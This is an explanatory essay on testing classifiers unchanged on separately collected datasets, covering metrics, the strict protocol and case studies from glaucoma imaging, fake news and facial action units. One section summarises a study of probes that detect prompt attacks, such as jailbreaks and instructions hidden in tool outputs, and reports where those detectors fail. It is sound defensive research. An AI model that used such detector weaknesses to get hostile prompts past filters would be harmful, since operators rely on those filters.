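# Zero-adaptation cross-dataset evaluation of classifiers: what it measures and what it leaves out

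## Training on one dataset and testing on another

In a zero-adaptation cross-dataset evaluation, researchers train a classifier on one or more datasets and test it, unchanged, on a separately collected dataset that they did not use to build it. They then compare the result with the classifier's score on the kind of data it was trained on. The practice became common in computer vision in the 2010s, and researchers now also apply it to medical images, hospital records and text.

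A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example photographs of the eye into "glaucoma" and "healthy". A learning algorithm takes a few hundred or many thousand examples with known answers and adjusts the program's weights (its internal numbers) until the outputs match those answers as closely as possible. For a new input, the classifier computes a score, usually between 0 and 1, which should be high for the class of interest (the positives) and low for the rest (the negatives). To turn scores into decisions, someone has to pick a threshold. The classifier then labels an input positive if its score is at or above the threshold and negative if it is below.

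### The measures

In an invented test, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 labels 100 eye photographs, 20 with glaucoma and 80 without. Sensitivity is the share of positives it identifies correctly, here 16 of 20, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of negatives it identifies correctly, here 60 of 80, or 0.75. Balanced accuracy is the mean of these two, 0.775. It is safer than plain accuracy when one class is rare, because a classifier that labels every photograph healthy would get 80 of these 100 right but have a balanced accuracy of only 0.50. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might let the same classifier identify 18 of the 20 positives but only 44 of the 80 negatives, which would raise sensitivity to 0.90 and reduce specificity to 0.55.

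AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, and it does not depend on a threshold. Twenty photographs with glaucoma and 80 without make 1,600 pairs. If the glaucoma photograph has the higher score in 1,360 of them, the AUC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about eight of ten photographs with scores near 0.8 should show glaucoma.

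A classifier can have a high AUC and still be useless. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give the example of ADNEX in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and it had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, because the patients would stay in the same order. But no patient would then reach 10%, a common threshold for advanced surgery, so sensitivity would be zero. A classifier can have a milder form of this problem on a new dataset, where it may keep much of its ranking but lose its calibration.

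### Why a random split is not enough

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle one dataset, train on most of it and test on the rest. This in-domain test exposes memorisation, since a classifier that has only stored its training examples will do badly on the held-out ones. It cannot show whether the classifier relies on something the whole dataset has in common. For example, ACRIMA, a public set of 705 eye photographs, comes from a single centre in Valencia, and its images are all strongly saturated orange-red crops around the optic disc. However the images are shuffled, the training and test sets share the same origin, cropping and expert labelling habits.

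Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five standard neural networks on ACRIMA, a public glaucoma dataset. Their mean AUC was 0.998 on held-out ACRIMA images. On two other public glaucoma datasets, the same networks had a mean AUC of 0.702 (ORIGA) and 0.660 (RIM-ONE DL).

Medical statisticians call testing a model on data from its training dataset internal validation, and testing it on another dataset external validation. Van Calster and colleagues say external validation requires patients from a different place, time or setting, and from a population in which doctors might use the model. Many public datasets do not clearly meet the requirement about population.

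### The strict protocol

In the strict form of the evaluation nothing from the target dataset, labelled or unlabelled, may influence the classifier. The steps are these:

1. Choose a source dataset for training and a separately collected target dataset for testing.
2. Match the labels, so that "positive" means the same thing in both, and drop classes that have no counterpart.
3. Split the source into training, validation and test parts. Fit the weights on the training part. Use the validation part for every other choice: when to stop training, which settings and preprocessing to keep, where to put the threshold.
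4. Freeze everything.
5. Score the frozen classifier on the source's test part, which gives the in-domain result.
6. Score it once on the target and report what comes out.

Testing on the target only once matters because a researcher who looks at the target score, changes a setting and tries again is using the target as tuning data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, do not count model selection on the test data as valid benchmarking, even with a cap on the number of looks. Earlier exposure to the target can also be much harder to see, as when a base model's pretraining data already contained it.

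In the glaucoma study, for example, Rahman and colleagues split each source dataset 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets. They kept the weights with the best validation AUC and set the threshold that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity on the validation images. They then tested on the other datasets in full. Averaged over all the sources, specificity fell from 0.870 on the source dataset to 0.506 on the other datasets, and sensitivity fell from 0.831 to 0.726.

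Some of that loss may come from how the threshold was chosen rather than from the new data. For 13 of the 15 networks trained on ACRIMA, the AUC on the validation data was exactly 1.0, so many thresholds were equally good there and the choice among them was nearly arbitrary. Van Calster and colleagues also object to this way of choosing a threshold because it treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. The strict protocol restricts which data may be used to set the threshold, but it doesn't ensure that the rule for setting it is sensible.

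### Two layouts

With several datasets to hand, researchers usually arrange the tests in one of two ways. One is a matrix, with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. Here is an invented example with AUCs:

| Training dataset | Test on A | Test on B | Test on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The diagonal cells are the in-domain tests, and their mean is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.88) / 3 = 0.91. The other six cells are cross-dataset tests, and their mean is 4.38 / 6 = 0.73. The transfer gap is the in-domain score minus the score on the target, so here it is 0.91 − 0.73 = 0.18. In the real three-by-three matrix of Rahman and colleagues, the in-domain mean was 0.913, the cross-dataset mean was 0.702, and the gap was 0.211 (95% confidence interval 0.135 to 0.286).

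The gap can mislead without the two scores behind it, because a low within-dataset score also makes it small. Networks trained on ORIGA had the best cross-dataset AUC of the three sources, 0.750, but their gap of just 0.058 was small mostly because their within-dataset AUC was only 0.808.

In the other layout, leave-one-dataset-out (LODO), researchers train a classifier on all the datasets but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each dataset has been the target. With A, B and C, this produces three classifiers and three cross-dataset scores. LODO is closer to what a developer would do, since few people with three datasets would train on only one. Researchers also use it to test detectors of prompt attacks (text written to make a language model disobey its instructions). However, LODO doesn't give separate scores for each pair of datasets. If the score on C is bad, only the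 matrix can show whether A or B was the worse training set for it.

Pooling training datasets does not always help. When Rahman and colleagues trained networks on two of three glaucoma datasets together and tested on the third, the mean AUC was 0.695, compared with 0.702 for networks trained on a single dataset. On average, the pooled networks scored 0.034 higher than those trained on the worse single source and 0.048 lower than those trained on the better one, but identifying the better source would have required labels from the target dataset.

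### Where the practice comes from

In 2011 Torralba and Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, complained that hardly any papers in object recognition trained on one dataset and tested on another. They opened with a game called Name That Dataset. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known collections and trained a simple classifier to tell which collection an image came from. The classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

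They then trained classifiers for cars and people on each of six datasets and tested them on all six. They measured average precision, which, like AUC, summarises a ranking over all thresholds. For classifying images by whether they contain a car, the mean was 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones. Training on Caltech-101, where objects sit in the centre of the picture in stereotyped poses, gave 96.9% on Caltech-101 itself and 26.7% on the other datasets. They judged existing datasets, as training data for real-world use, to be "better than nothing, but not by much".

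In a few cases, classifiers scored higher on other datasets than on the one they were trained on. Classifiers trained on ImageNet to find people scored 20.7% on ImageNet and an average of 33.9% on the other five datasets, because two of those five were very easy. A transfer gap therefore reflects both the effect of changing datasets and the difficulty of the target dataset, and the two effects can't be separated using the gap alone.

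Torralba and Efros named four sources of bias: which images the collectors choose, how photographers frame their subjects, how annotators label things, and which counterexamples the dataset includes. When they kept the cars from one dataset, SUN09, but drew the counterexamples (non-cars) from all six, average precision for car detection fell from 67.6% to 53.8%.

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a classifier to identify which of three huge web collections an image came from. It reached 84.7% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of this accuracy to image resolution, which leaves faint traces even after resizing. When they grouped the images by content instead, the datasets were almost impossible to tell apart. This suggests that the collections depict similar things, but in cross-dataset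 testing a classifier could presumably rely on resolution traces as readily as on real differences in subject.

Comparing datasets also takes a lot of clerical work, as Tommasi, Tuytelaars and Caputo (2014) found when they aligned twelve image collections in *A Testbed for Cross-Dataset Analysis*. They produced a dense set of 40 classes shared by four large collections, and a sparse set of 105 classes, each present in at least four of the twelve. The word "bat" meant the animal in most collections but sports equipment in SUN. A "saddle" belonged to a horse in one dataset and a bicycle in another, and two SUN images labelled as skateboards showed snowboards. A classifier that gets such an image wrong may still have generalised well. The conference version by Tommasi and Tuytelaars (2014) added first experiments in adapting classifiers to the target dataset. A year later, in *A Deeper Look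 at Dataset Bias*, Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) examined whether the features that neural networks learn would solve the problem of dataset bias.

From 2020, much of this work moved to large benchmarks for "domain generalisation", where a domain can be a dataset, a hospital or a style of drawing. For DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time in seven image collections and trained 45,900 networks. Careful ordinary training on the pooled source data did as well as the methods designed for domain generalisation. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) gathered ten datasets in *WILDS* with shifts that occur in practice, such as tumour slides from a new hospital or wildlife photographs from new camera traps.

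Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated this evaluation for combinations such as video with sound, using both the matrix and the leave-one-out layout, and again found only marginal gains over ordinary training. They also trained an "oracle" on the target itself. In one task, recognising the same actions in humans, animals and cartoons from video and sound, the best transferred method averaged 70.95% and the oracle 92.81%. Because both figures come from the same targets, the comparison isn't distorted by some datasets being harder than others. Researchers still use the older datasets as well. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports leave-one-out results on a benchmark built from four of the six datasets in the 2011 matrix.

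### What the protocol is not

A zero-adaptation cross-dataset test changes the dataset but keeps the same classes. The word "zero" can lead readers to confuse it with zero-shot learning, which Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, define by training and test classes that do not overlap. A zero-shot classifier therefore needs side information, such as a list of an animal's attributes, to name a species absent from its training images.

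In the scheme of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, unsupervised domain adaptation gives the algorithm unlabelled target inputs during training, whereas domain generalisation gives it no target data. The distinction can be subtle. Rahman and colleagues allowed a colour correction that shifts each target image towards the average colours of the source, because it needs only that image and the source, but they ruled out matching colours to the target dataset as a whole. The strict protocol also excludes light adaptation, such as setting a new threshold from a few labelled target examples.

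Tests with artificial corruptions distort images from the original dataset. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, at five strengths each, to ImageNet's validation images. Because the underlying photographs and their labels are the same, such a test leaves out most of what separates one collection from another. It is a poor substitute for testing on another dataset, because robustness to synthetic changes predicts robustness to natural ones weakly at best, according to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020).

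People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about how much the strict score matters. Some think it should be the main measure of how well a classifier generalises. Others think results after light adaptation to the new dataset should be reported alongside it, since few users would install a classifier without adjusting it. Still others think neither score can replace a test where people will use the classifier.

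## The case for the strict test

People who want the strict score to be the main measure of generalisation mostly work on problems where in-domain scores are already close to perfect. Their argument has four premises:

1. In-domain scores reward shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in one dataset for reasons that do not hold elsewhere.
2. A frozen classifier cannot repair a shortcut after the fact, so its score on a new dataset shows what it really learned.
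3. One rule for everyone, with no target data at all, makes methods comparable.
4. For rare or new events there may be no target labels to adapt with, so a test that assumes some labels describes a situation that users won't be in.

On this view adaptation hides a fault, and a classifier that needs it has not generalised.

### Shortcuts in a news collection

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of 44,898 news articles. All the real articles come from one newswire, and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it in F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (precision is the share of positive labels that are correct). Verma trained one classifier on each article's subject label alone, and it scored 1.000 because the real and fake articles have no subject labels in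 common.

After removing that field, the newswire's name and the duplicate articles, Verma still got an F1 of 0.981 from a simple classifier based on word frequencies. Deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words only lowered it to 0.926. The signal was spread across the publishers' house styles, with attribution phrases and weekday names on one side and image credits and mentions of video on the other.

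House style is weak evidence of truth, and the classifiers did badly on LIAR, a separate set of 1,267 short political claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Three classifiers trained on the news articles had AUCs of 0.54 to 0.57 on LIAR, and all three were less accurate than always answering "real". The comparison is a little unfair because the claims average 18 words and the articles 415, so some of the drop in performance may come from the change of format.

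Verma also trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others within the same collection, which keeps the format fixed. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that Verma fine-tuned for the task, lost 12.9 points of average precision on the new subjects. The best word-frequency classifier lost 5.2, although DistilBERT had done better in-domain. DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9995 on the validation data and 0.26 on the new subjects. This is probably the best evidence for the first premise, because the in-domain scores overstated how well both classifiers would do on new subjects and ranked the wrong one higher. Verma advises people who use this collection to report nothing about generalisation unless they report a shifted evaluation.

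### Prompt attacks from 18 datasets

The most detailed study of this kind is Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which covers prompt attacks. Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract secrets. The rest are ordinary text such as office emails and general questions. Two datasets used the same set-up, so Fomin merged them for the LODO test, leaving 17 rounds.

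The classifiers were linear probes, which take a language model's activations (its internal numbers) as input rather than the prompt text. Fomin ran each prompt through a frozen language model, recorded the activations at the end of the user's message, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

Fomin then scored the probes with five-fold cross-validation and with LODO. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. In LODO, the researcher tests the probe on a dataset that was left out of its training.

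| Language model | Cross-validated AUC | LODO AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The losses range from about 8 to 17 points. The four language models also look interchangeable under cross-validation, where the best and worst differ by 0.003, but under LODO the gap is 0.091.

For six datasets with official test sets, Fomin compared the Llama probe's accuracy on the official test set with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. The gap ranged from 1.2 points (97.9% against 96.7%) to 25.4 points (94.5% against 69.1%). The two figures for each dataset come from different samples, so small differences mean little. Over all 17 rounds, LODO accuracy ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%. It also depended heavily on the language model. In one tool-output dataset, the probe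 caught 98.9% of the attacks with Llama and none with the smallest Qwen.

These scores are not perfectly strict. For the models other than Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin chose which layer to read based on aggregate LODO performance, so the left-out datasets had some influence on model selection. That can only have raised the LODO scores, and choosing the layer without those datasets would presumably have widened the gap.

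### Telling the datasets apart

To test whether the probes could exploit dataset quirks, Fomin adapted the 2011 game Name That Dataset, training a linear classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's activations as a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature matches one concept. The classifier identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 89.1% when trained on raw activations and 5.6% by chance.

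This matters because eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a classifier can label those prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from.

Fomin then looked for the individual features responsible, using a measure called coefficient retention. Let w be the weight of a feature in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and let w(−i) be its weight when dataset i is left out. Then:

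retention = the smallest value of w(−i) / w over all the datasets i

For instance, a feature might have a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, 1.9 without dataset A, 2.1 without B and 0.2 without C. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.10, so its retention is 0.10, meaning nearly all of its weight depends on C. A feature with a retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. If the weight changes sign, retention is negative.

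Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. With Llama, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts, compared with 44% with Gemma. The share depends on the cut-off, and for Llama it ranges from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so simply checking where they fire would not have identified them as shortcuts.

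However, low retention does not prove that a feature is a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that really detects that attack will also lose its weight when that dataset is missing.

Fomin also tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on its training datasets, six with Llama and one with Gemma.

| Fix | Change in LODO accuracy (points) |
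|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

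None came close to closing the gap, although Fomin did not tune them exhaustively. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset of email attacks but lowered it by 34.4 points on the tool-output attacks, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so it is hard to remove the first without damaging the second.

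### What the prompt-attack gap leaves open

None of this shows that shortcuts cause the gap, and Fomin does not claim that they do. When Fomin removed all 14 shortcut features, the mean AUC over the datasets with both classes went from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features evidently carried the same information, just as deleting 1,000 words barely affected the news classifier. Even without learning any shortcut, a probe may miss one kind of attack because it was trained on too few examples of it, which may explain some of the loss. When Fomin left out both datasets of direct harmful requests together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

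The single-class datasets also make accuracy hard to interpret. If every prompt in a dataset is malicious, accuracy equals sensitivity, and a probe that flags everything scores 100%. Fomin therefore repeated the comparison on five datasets that contain both classes, and the weighted gap was still 12.5 points. Adding a sixth dataset that is 95% malicious raised the gap to 41.1 points, which shows how much one imbalanced dataset can change the average.

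A single-class dataset has no AUC of its own, because it has no pairs of positives and negatives to compare. Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 rounds and computed one overall AUC. But each round has a different classifier, and their scores may not be on the same scale.

Suppose classifier A scores every attack in its test set 0.9 and every benign prompt 0.6, while classifier B, on a different test set, scores attacks 0.5 and benign prompts 0.2. Each classifier ranks its own test set perfectly, so each has an AUC of 1. If the two sets have the same number of attacks and the same number of benign prompts, the pooled AUC is only 0.75, because B's attacks score below A's benign prompts. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) describes this problem. It also explains that averaging the AUCs of the separate cross-validation rounds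 avoids it, but that this is impossible if a round has no positives.

Offsets can arise systematically. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, studied tests that leave out one example at a time. Leaving out a positive makes positives slightly rarer in the training data, and many classifiers then score everything a little lower, including the held-out positive. Logistic regression had a mean pooled AUC of 0.23 on purely random data, where a fair test gives 0.5.

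Fomin's design could produce the same effect. Based on the published dataset sizes, leaving out the largest all-malicious dataset lowers the malicious share of the training data to about 41%, while leaving out a large benign one raises it to about 52%. However, Fomin weighted the two classes equally during training, and Austin and colleagues found that balancing the classes equally in every round removes the bias. This source of error is therefore probably small, but others may remain.

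Pooling can't be the whole explanation. Each of the six mixed datasets has an AUC from a single classifier, and with Llama these AUCs ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. A probe with an AUC of 0.655 ranks examples badly, however its scores are scaled.

### What freezing reveals

The second premise is true almost by definition, since a classifier can't unlearn a shortcut while its weights are frozen. It is harder to justify treating the strict score as a measure of how much a classifier relies on shortcuts.

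A shortcut doesn't lower a classifier's score when it also works on the target data. When Verma trained on older articles and tested on newer ones, average precision fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9964, because the newswire's style hadn't changed. The same could easily happen with two datasets whose collectors had similar habits. Fomin accepts that LODO understates the problem when the datasets share a methodology.

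The strict score can also fall for reasons that have little to do with shortcuts. In Verma's test on new subjects, fake articles made up 12% of the test data, compared with 46% in the ordinary random split. The F1 of the best word-frequency classifier fell from 0.991 to 0.807, but it was 0.943 when Verma resampled the test articles to restore the original mix. DistilBERT's F1 of 0.26 would have been 0.80 with the best possible threshold. In the prompt-attack study, the best threshold was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another.

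Defenders of the strict test reply that a classifier with an unusable threshold is unusable, however well it might have done with a better one. Verma makes this point, noting that recalibration needs target data "that a real deployment would not possess". That may be right, but it is an argument about what data users have. A strict AUC or average precision is much better than a strict F1 for detecting shortcuts, and a single strict number that mixes the two kinds of failure isn't a good guide to either.

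### One rule for every method

If a test permits adaptation, researchers have to decide how many target labels to allow, which examples to label and how long to spend tuning. A team that allows itself more labels or more tuning may beat one with a better method. Banning target data removes these choices. Some researchers would also like to eliminate the random split, because which examples land in each part can determine which method wins.

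In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of split affects scores for detecting facial action units. These are the small muscle movements, such as raising the cheeks or pressing the lips together, that psychologists use to describe expressions. The researchers randomly divided the subjects of BP4D+, a standard video dataset, into three folds and repeated this four times, always keeping each person entirely in training or entirely in testing. Only the split changed, yet the F1 scores varied considerably. The 95% margin for an action unit's F1 score, taken as 1.96 standard deviations across the folds, averaged ±0.065. It was about ±0.02 for raising the cheeks, which is common in that dataset, and ±0.156 for pressing the lips together, which is rare. The average margin for AUC was ±0.034.

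They list 17 methods published from 2021 to 2026 whose F1 scores on BP4D+ all lie between 0.627 and 0.668, and conclude that much of this ranking could be noise. The comparison is somewhat too harsh, because the ±0.065 margin applies to one action unit on one fold. The published figures are averages over action units and usually over folds, which cancels part of the noise. Averaging over three independent folds would by itself reduce the margin to about ±0.038. Methods tested on identical folds also share some of the same noise. Even so, the improvements of 0.01 or 0.02 that are typical in this field look doubtful.

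The alternative is leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation with five datasets. Its rule is as strict as any in the literature. No people, video frames, statistics or validation signals from the left-out dataset may influence training or the choice of settings. The classification threshold stays at 0.5. Each left-out dataset is tested whole, so the result doesn't depend on a random split.

The table below shows results for four of the five most common action units in BP4D+. Each cell gives the base rate (how often the action unit occurs in that dataset) as a percentage, followed by the F1 when that dataset was the target. UNBC consists of recordings of people with shoulder pain.

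| Target dataset | Cheeks raised | Eyelids tightened | Upper lip raised | Lip corners pulled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP4D+ | 50%, 0.85 | 66%, 0.85 | 65%, 0.89 | 58%, 0.88 |
| BP4D | 46%, 0.80 | 55%, 0.80 | 59%, 0.85 | 56%, 0.86 |
| GFT | 29%, 0.74 | 37%, 0.56 | 32%, 0.53 | 26%, 0.77 |
| DISFA | 15%, 0.59 | no labels | no labels | 24%, 0.76 |
| UNBC | 12%, 0.42 | 7%, 0.22 | 1%, 0.04 | 14%, 0.49 |

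In all four columns, the F1 scores follow the same order as the base rates. The fifth action unit, dimpling at the corners of the mouth, doesn't fit this pattern, since it occurs in 53% of the GFT frames but had an F1 of only 0.08 there. Where the pattern holds, it is partly a result of how F1 is calculated. A detector with sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 has an F1 of 0.83 if 60% of the frames are positive and 0.07 if 1% are, because at 1% the false alarms far outnumber the correct detections. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, and it fell much less. For the raised upper lip, F1 was on average 0.472 lower on the target than on the source datasets, while AUC was 0.071 lower. The best results also came on BP4D and BP4D+, which are closely related, and when one was the target, the other was in the training pool.

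Hinduja and colleagues conclude that LODO gives more stable findings than cross-validation. They ran it with only one detector, so they haven't shown that LODO would rank competing detectors more reliably, as the third premise requires.

Better evidence on ranking comes from medical segmentation, where a model labels each pixel of a scan or photograph, for example as tumour or background. In *U-Bench*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained 100 variants of U-Net on 20 datasets and tested them unchanged on eight more. U-Net is a neural network from 2015 that still dominates the field. The team scored the models by intersection over union, the area where the model's outline and the expert's overlap divided by the total area the two cover. Of 100 recent papers they surveyed, 84% had skipped this kind of cross-dataset test.

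In-domain, a decade of new designs improved the best score by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average, and more than 80% of the variants were not significantly better than the original U-Net. On the unseen datasets, the average improvement was above 3 points in most types of imaging. The original U-Net ranked 25th in-domain and 72nd on unseen data. A hospital that looked only at in-domain scores would have concluded that the old design was nearly as good as any other. If the goal is to rank methods, this is a strong argument for looking beyond the in-domain score.

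The benchmark pairs the eight unseen datasets with training datasets in nine combinations. The spread between strong and weak variants (the 90th percentile minus the 10th) was wider on the unseen dataset in six of them, the same in one and narrower in two. For chest X-rays it grew from 0.04 to 0.24, but for thyroid ultrasound it shrank from 0.12 to 0.08. Tang and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so some of the ordering is luck. Most of the ten best variants on unseen data also started from pretrained weights, while the plain U-Net did not. The ranking on unseen data may therefore reflect pretraining more than architecture, which is useful to know but isn't quite a comparison of designs.

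Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, found a similar pattern when they studied pretraining directly. They fine-tuned DINOv2, a general image model, on source datasets of bowel polyps, breast ultrasound and skin lesions, and compared it with U-Nets trained from scratch. With the full training data, DINOv2 was no more accurate than the U-Nets in-domain, but it outperformed them on all eight outside test sets. One of those test sets repeats images from another, and two come from the same archive as the skin training data.

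So unseen datasets do separate methods that in-domain scores can't. Under the third premise every method faces the same test, but the ranking still depends on which datasets and which language model the test uses. Fomin compared three kinds of probe with Llama: one on raw activations, one on sparse-autoencoder features, and a small neural network. The raw probe had the best pooled AUC, 0.912 against 0.838 and 0.841, but it was the most accurate on only five of the 17 datasets, and two of those were ties. With Gemma, the autoencoder probe did better than the raw one, with a LODO accuracy of 76.2% against 68.3%.

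### When there is nothing to adapt with

The fourth premise fits prompt attacks well. A new kind of attack has no labelled examples on its first day, so the detector already in use has to handle it without them. Rare events pose a milder version of the same problem. The raised upper lip appears in 1.1% of the labelled frames in UNBC, so getting 50 positive examples would require labelling about 4,500 randomly chosen frames.

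Leaving out a whole dataset (LODO) imitates that first day reasonably well, but only for attacks that stay the same. Fomin points out that it does not measure resistance to attackers who study the detector and change their approach. The shortage of labels is also often temporary, because a team that investigates its first incidents will soon have some.

An operator with no labelled attacks on the first day still has plenty of ordinary traffic, nearly all of it benign, and that is enough to set a threshold for a chosen rate of false alarms. Fomin did something close to this when comparing the probe with two filters from Meta, choosing the probe's threshold on the benign datasets alone. With false alarms at 3.0%, the same rate as Llama Guard, the probe caught 60.4% of the attacks hidden in outside data and Llama Guard caught 27.4%. At 0.4%, the rate of Prompt Guard 2, the probe caught 20.5%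 and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. A shortage of labels can't justify the strict protocol's ban on unlabelled target data, which would stop an operator from making even this adjustment with target traffic.

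## The case for reporting light adaptation alongside

Some researchers would keep the zero-adaptation score but also report a second score, measured after light adaptation on a small, stated amount of target data. They give three reasons. First, many users can label a few examples of their own. Second, a zero-adaptation score doesn't show whether the fault behind it would take an afternoon or a year to fix. Third, scoring a classifier on the target dataset requires target labels, so evaluators already have the data that adaptation needs.

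### What users can label

A hospital that buys a glaucoma classifier has eye doctors and an archive of photographs, so labelling fifty photographs is a small job. Ecologists who take a species classifier to a new habitat are in a similar position. *How many labels do you need?* (2026) gave marine species classifiers between 0 and 100 labelled target images per class and found that five to ten per class could help substantially. Chaurakoti and Kar write in *Perturbation-Aware Diffusion-Guided Hybrid Segmentation for Robust and Annotation-Efficient Plant Stress Phenotyping* (2026) that a good plant disease model should transfer reasonably well and adapt efficiently once a few target labels become available.

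Defenders of the strict test point out that the claim fails for new prompt attacks and is weak for rare events. Some labels also take time rather than effort. For a model that predicts whether a patient will have a second stroke within a year, the first complete labels are available only after a year. So the claim holds for many users but not all, and it gives no reason to drop the strict score.

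### Cheap faults and deep ones

Suppose a clinic tests two classifiers, A and B, on 100 photographs with glaucoma and 100 without, using the thresholds that came with them. A correctly identifies 22 of the positives and 98 of the negatives, and B correctly identifies 60 of each, so both have a balanced accuracy of 0.60. But A's scores are too low on photographs from the clinic's camera. If the clinic lowers A's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, A correctly identifies 88 positives and 86 negatives, which raises its balanced accuracy to 0.87. No threshold gets B above 0.62. The strict results therefore don't distinguish a classifier that needs only a new threshold from one that probably needs retraining.

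Medical statisticians make the same distinction. According to *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, simple recalibration is often enough when a model ranks new patients well but gives them the wrong probabilities. When the ranking is poor, researchers may have to revise the model more extensively.

A strict AUC would separate A from B without any adaptation, but it doesn't show how hard a bad ranking is to repair. A network may compute a useful feature, such as optic disc shape, but give most of the weight to one that only worked in the source dataset, such as colour saturation. Refitting its last layer on some target labels could then restore much of the ranking. Refitting would do little for a network that never learned disc shape. Both networks could have a strict AUC of 0.65, and someone would have to adapt them to tell which was which. *Few-Shot Adaptation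 Benchmark for Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a comparable result, in which two models with similar average accuracy before adaptation differed after it.

### The labels behind every target score

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) made the argument from evaluation labels early on in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook based on a University of Tübingen course. Domain generalisation allows developers no information from the target, but testing whether a classifier works there requires labelled target examples. The results then influence which settings people keep and which methods they build on, so information from the target enters development anyway. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore call benchmarking domain generalisation "contradictory". They think it makes sense to have a few labelled target examples, since the evaluation needs them anyway, and that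 the definition of domain generalisation may have to change to allow some validation on the target.

"Contradictory" seems too strong for a single test. If a team freezes a classifier, tests it once and changes nothing afterwards, the target labels can't influence the classifier. The word fits a whole field better, because many teams choose their next method based on scores on the same few datasets. Mucsányi and colleagues still accept benchmarks. Besides rules like those of the strict protocol, they suggest replacing the benchmarks occasionally and perhaps adding random noise to the reported accuracy. They don't propose reporting adapted scores beside strict ones, a further step that depends only on the labels existing and not on any contradiction.

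However, the people who label a benchmark are often not the people who will use the classifier. A company that downloads a prompt-attack detector and never tests it has no labels of its own, even if the benchmark has many. The argument works best for users who test a classifier on their own data before relying on it, as a hospital should. A hospital that has measured the strict score may have 200 labelled cases, and it would be odd to ignore them when setting the threshold.

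Labels used to check a model can be more useful for training it. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Weaker Than You Think* for weak supervision, which trains language models on easily obtained but unreliable labels from sources such as keyword rules. The best methods relied on clean labels to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. When Zhu and colleagues trained an ordinary model directly on those clean labels, it beat the specialised methods in almost all cases across eight datasets. For most of the text classification tasks, about ten clean examples per class were enough. Without any clean labels, the specialised methods did no better than the unreliable labels they started from.

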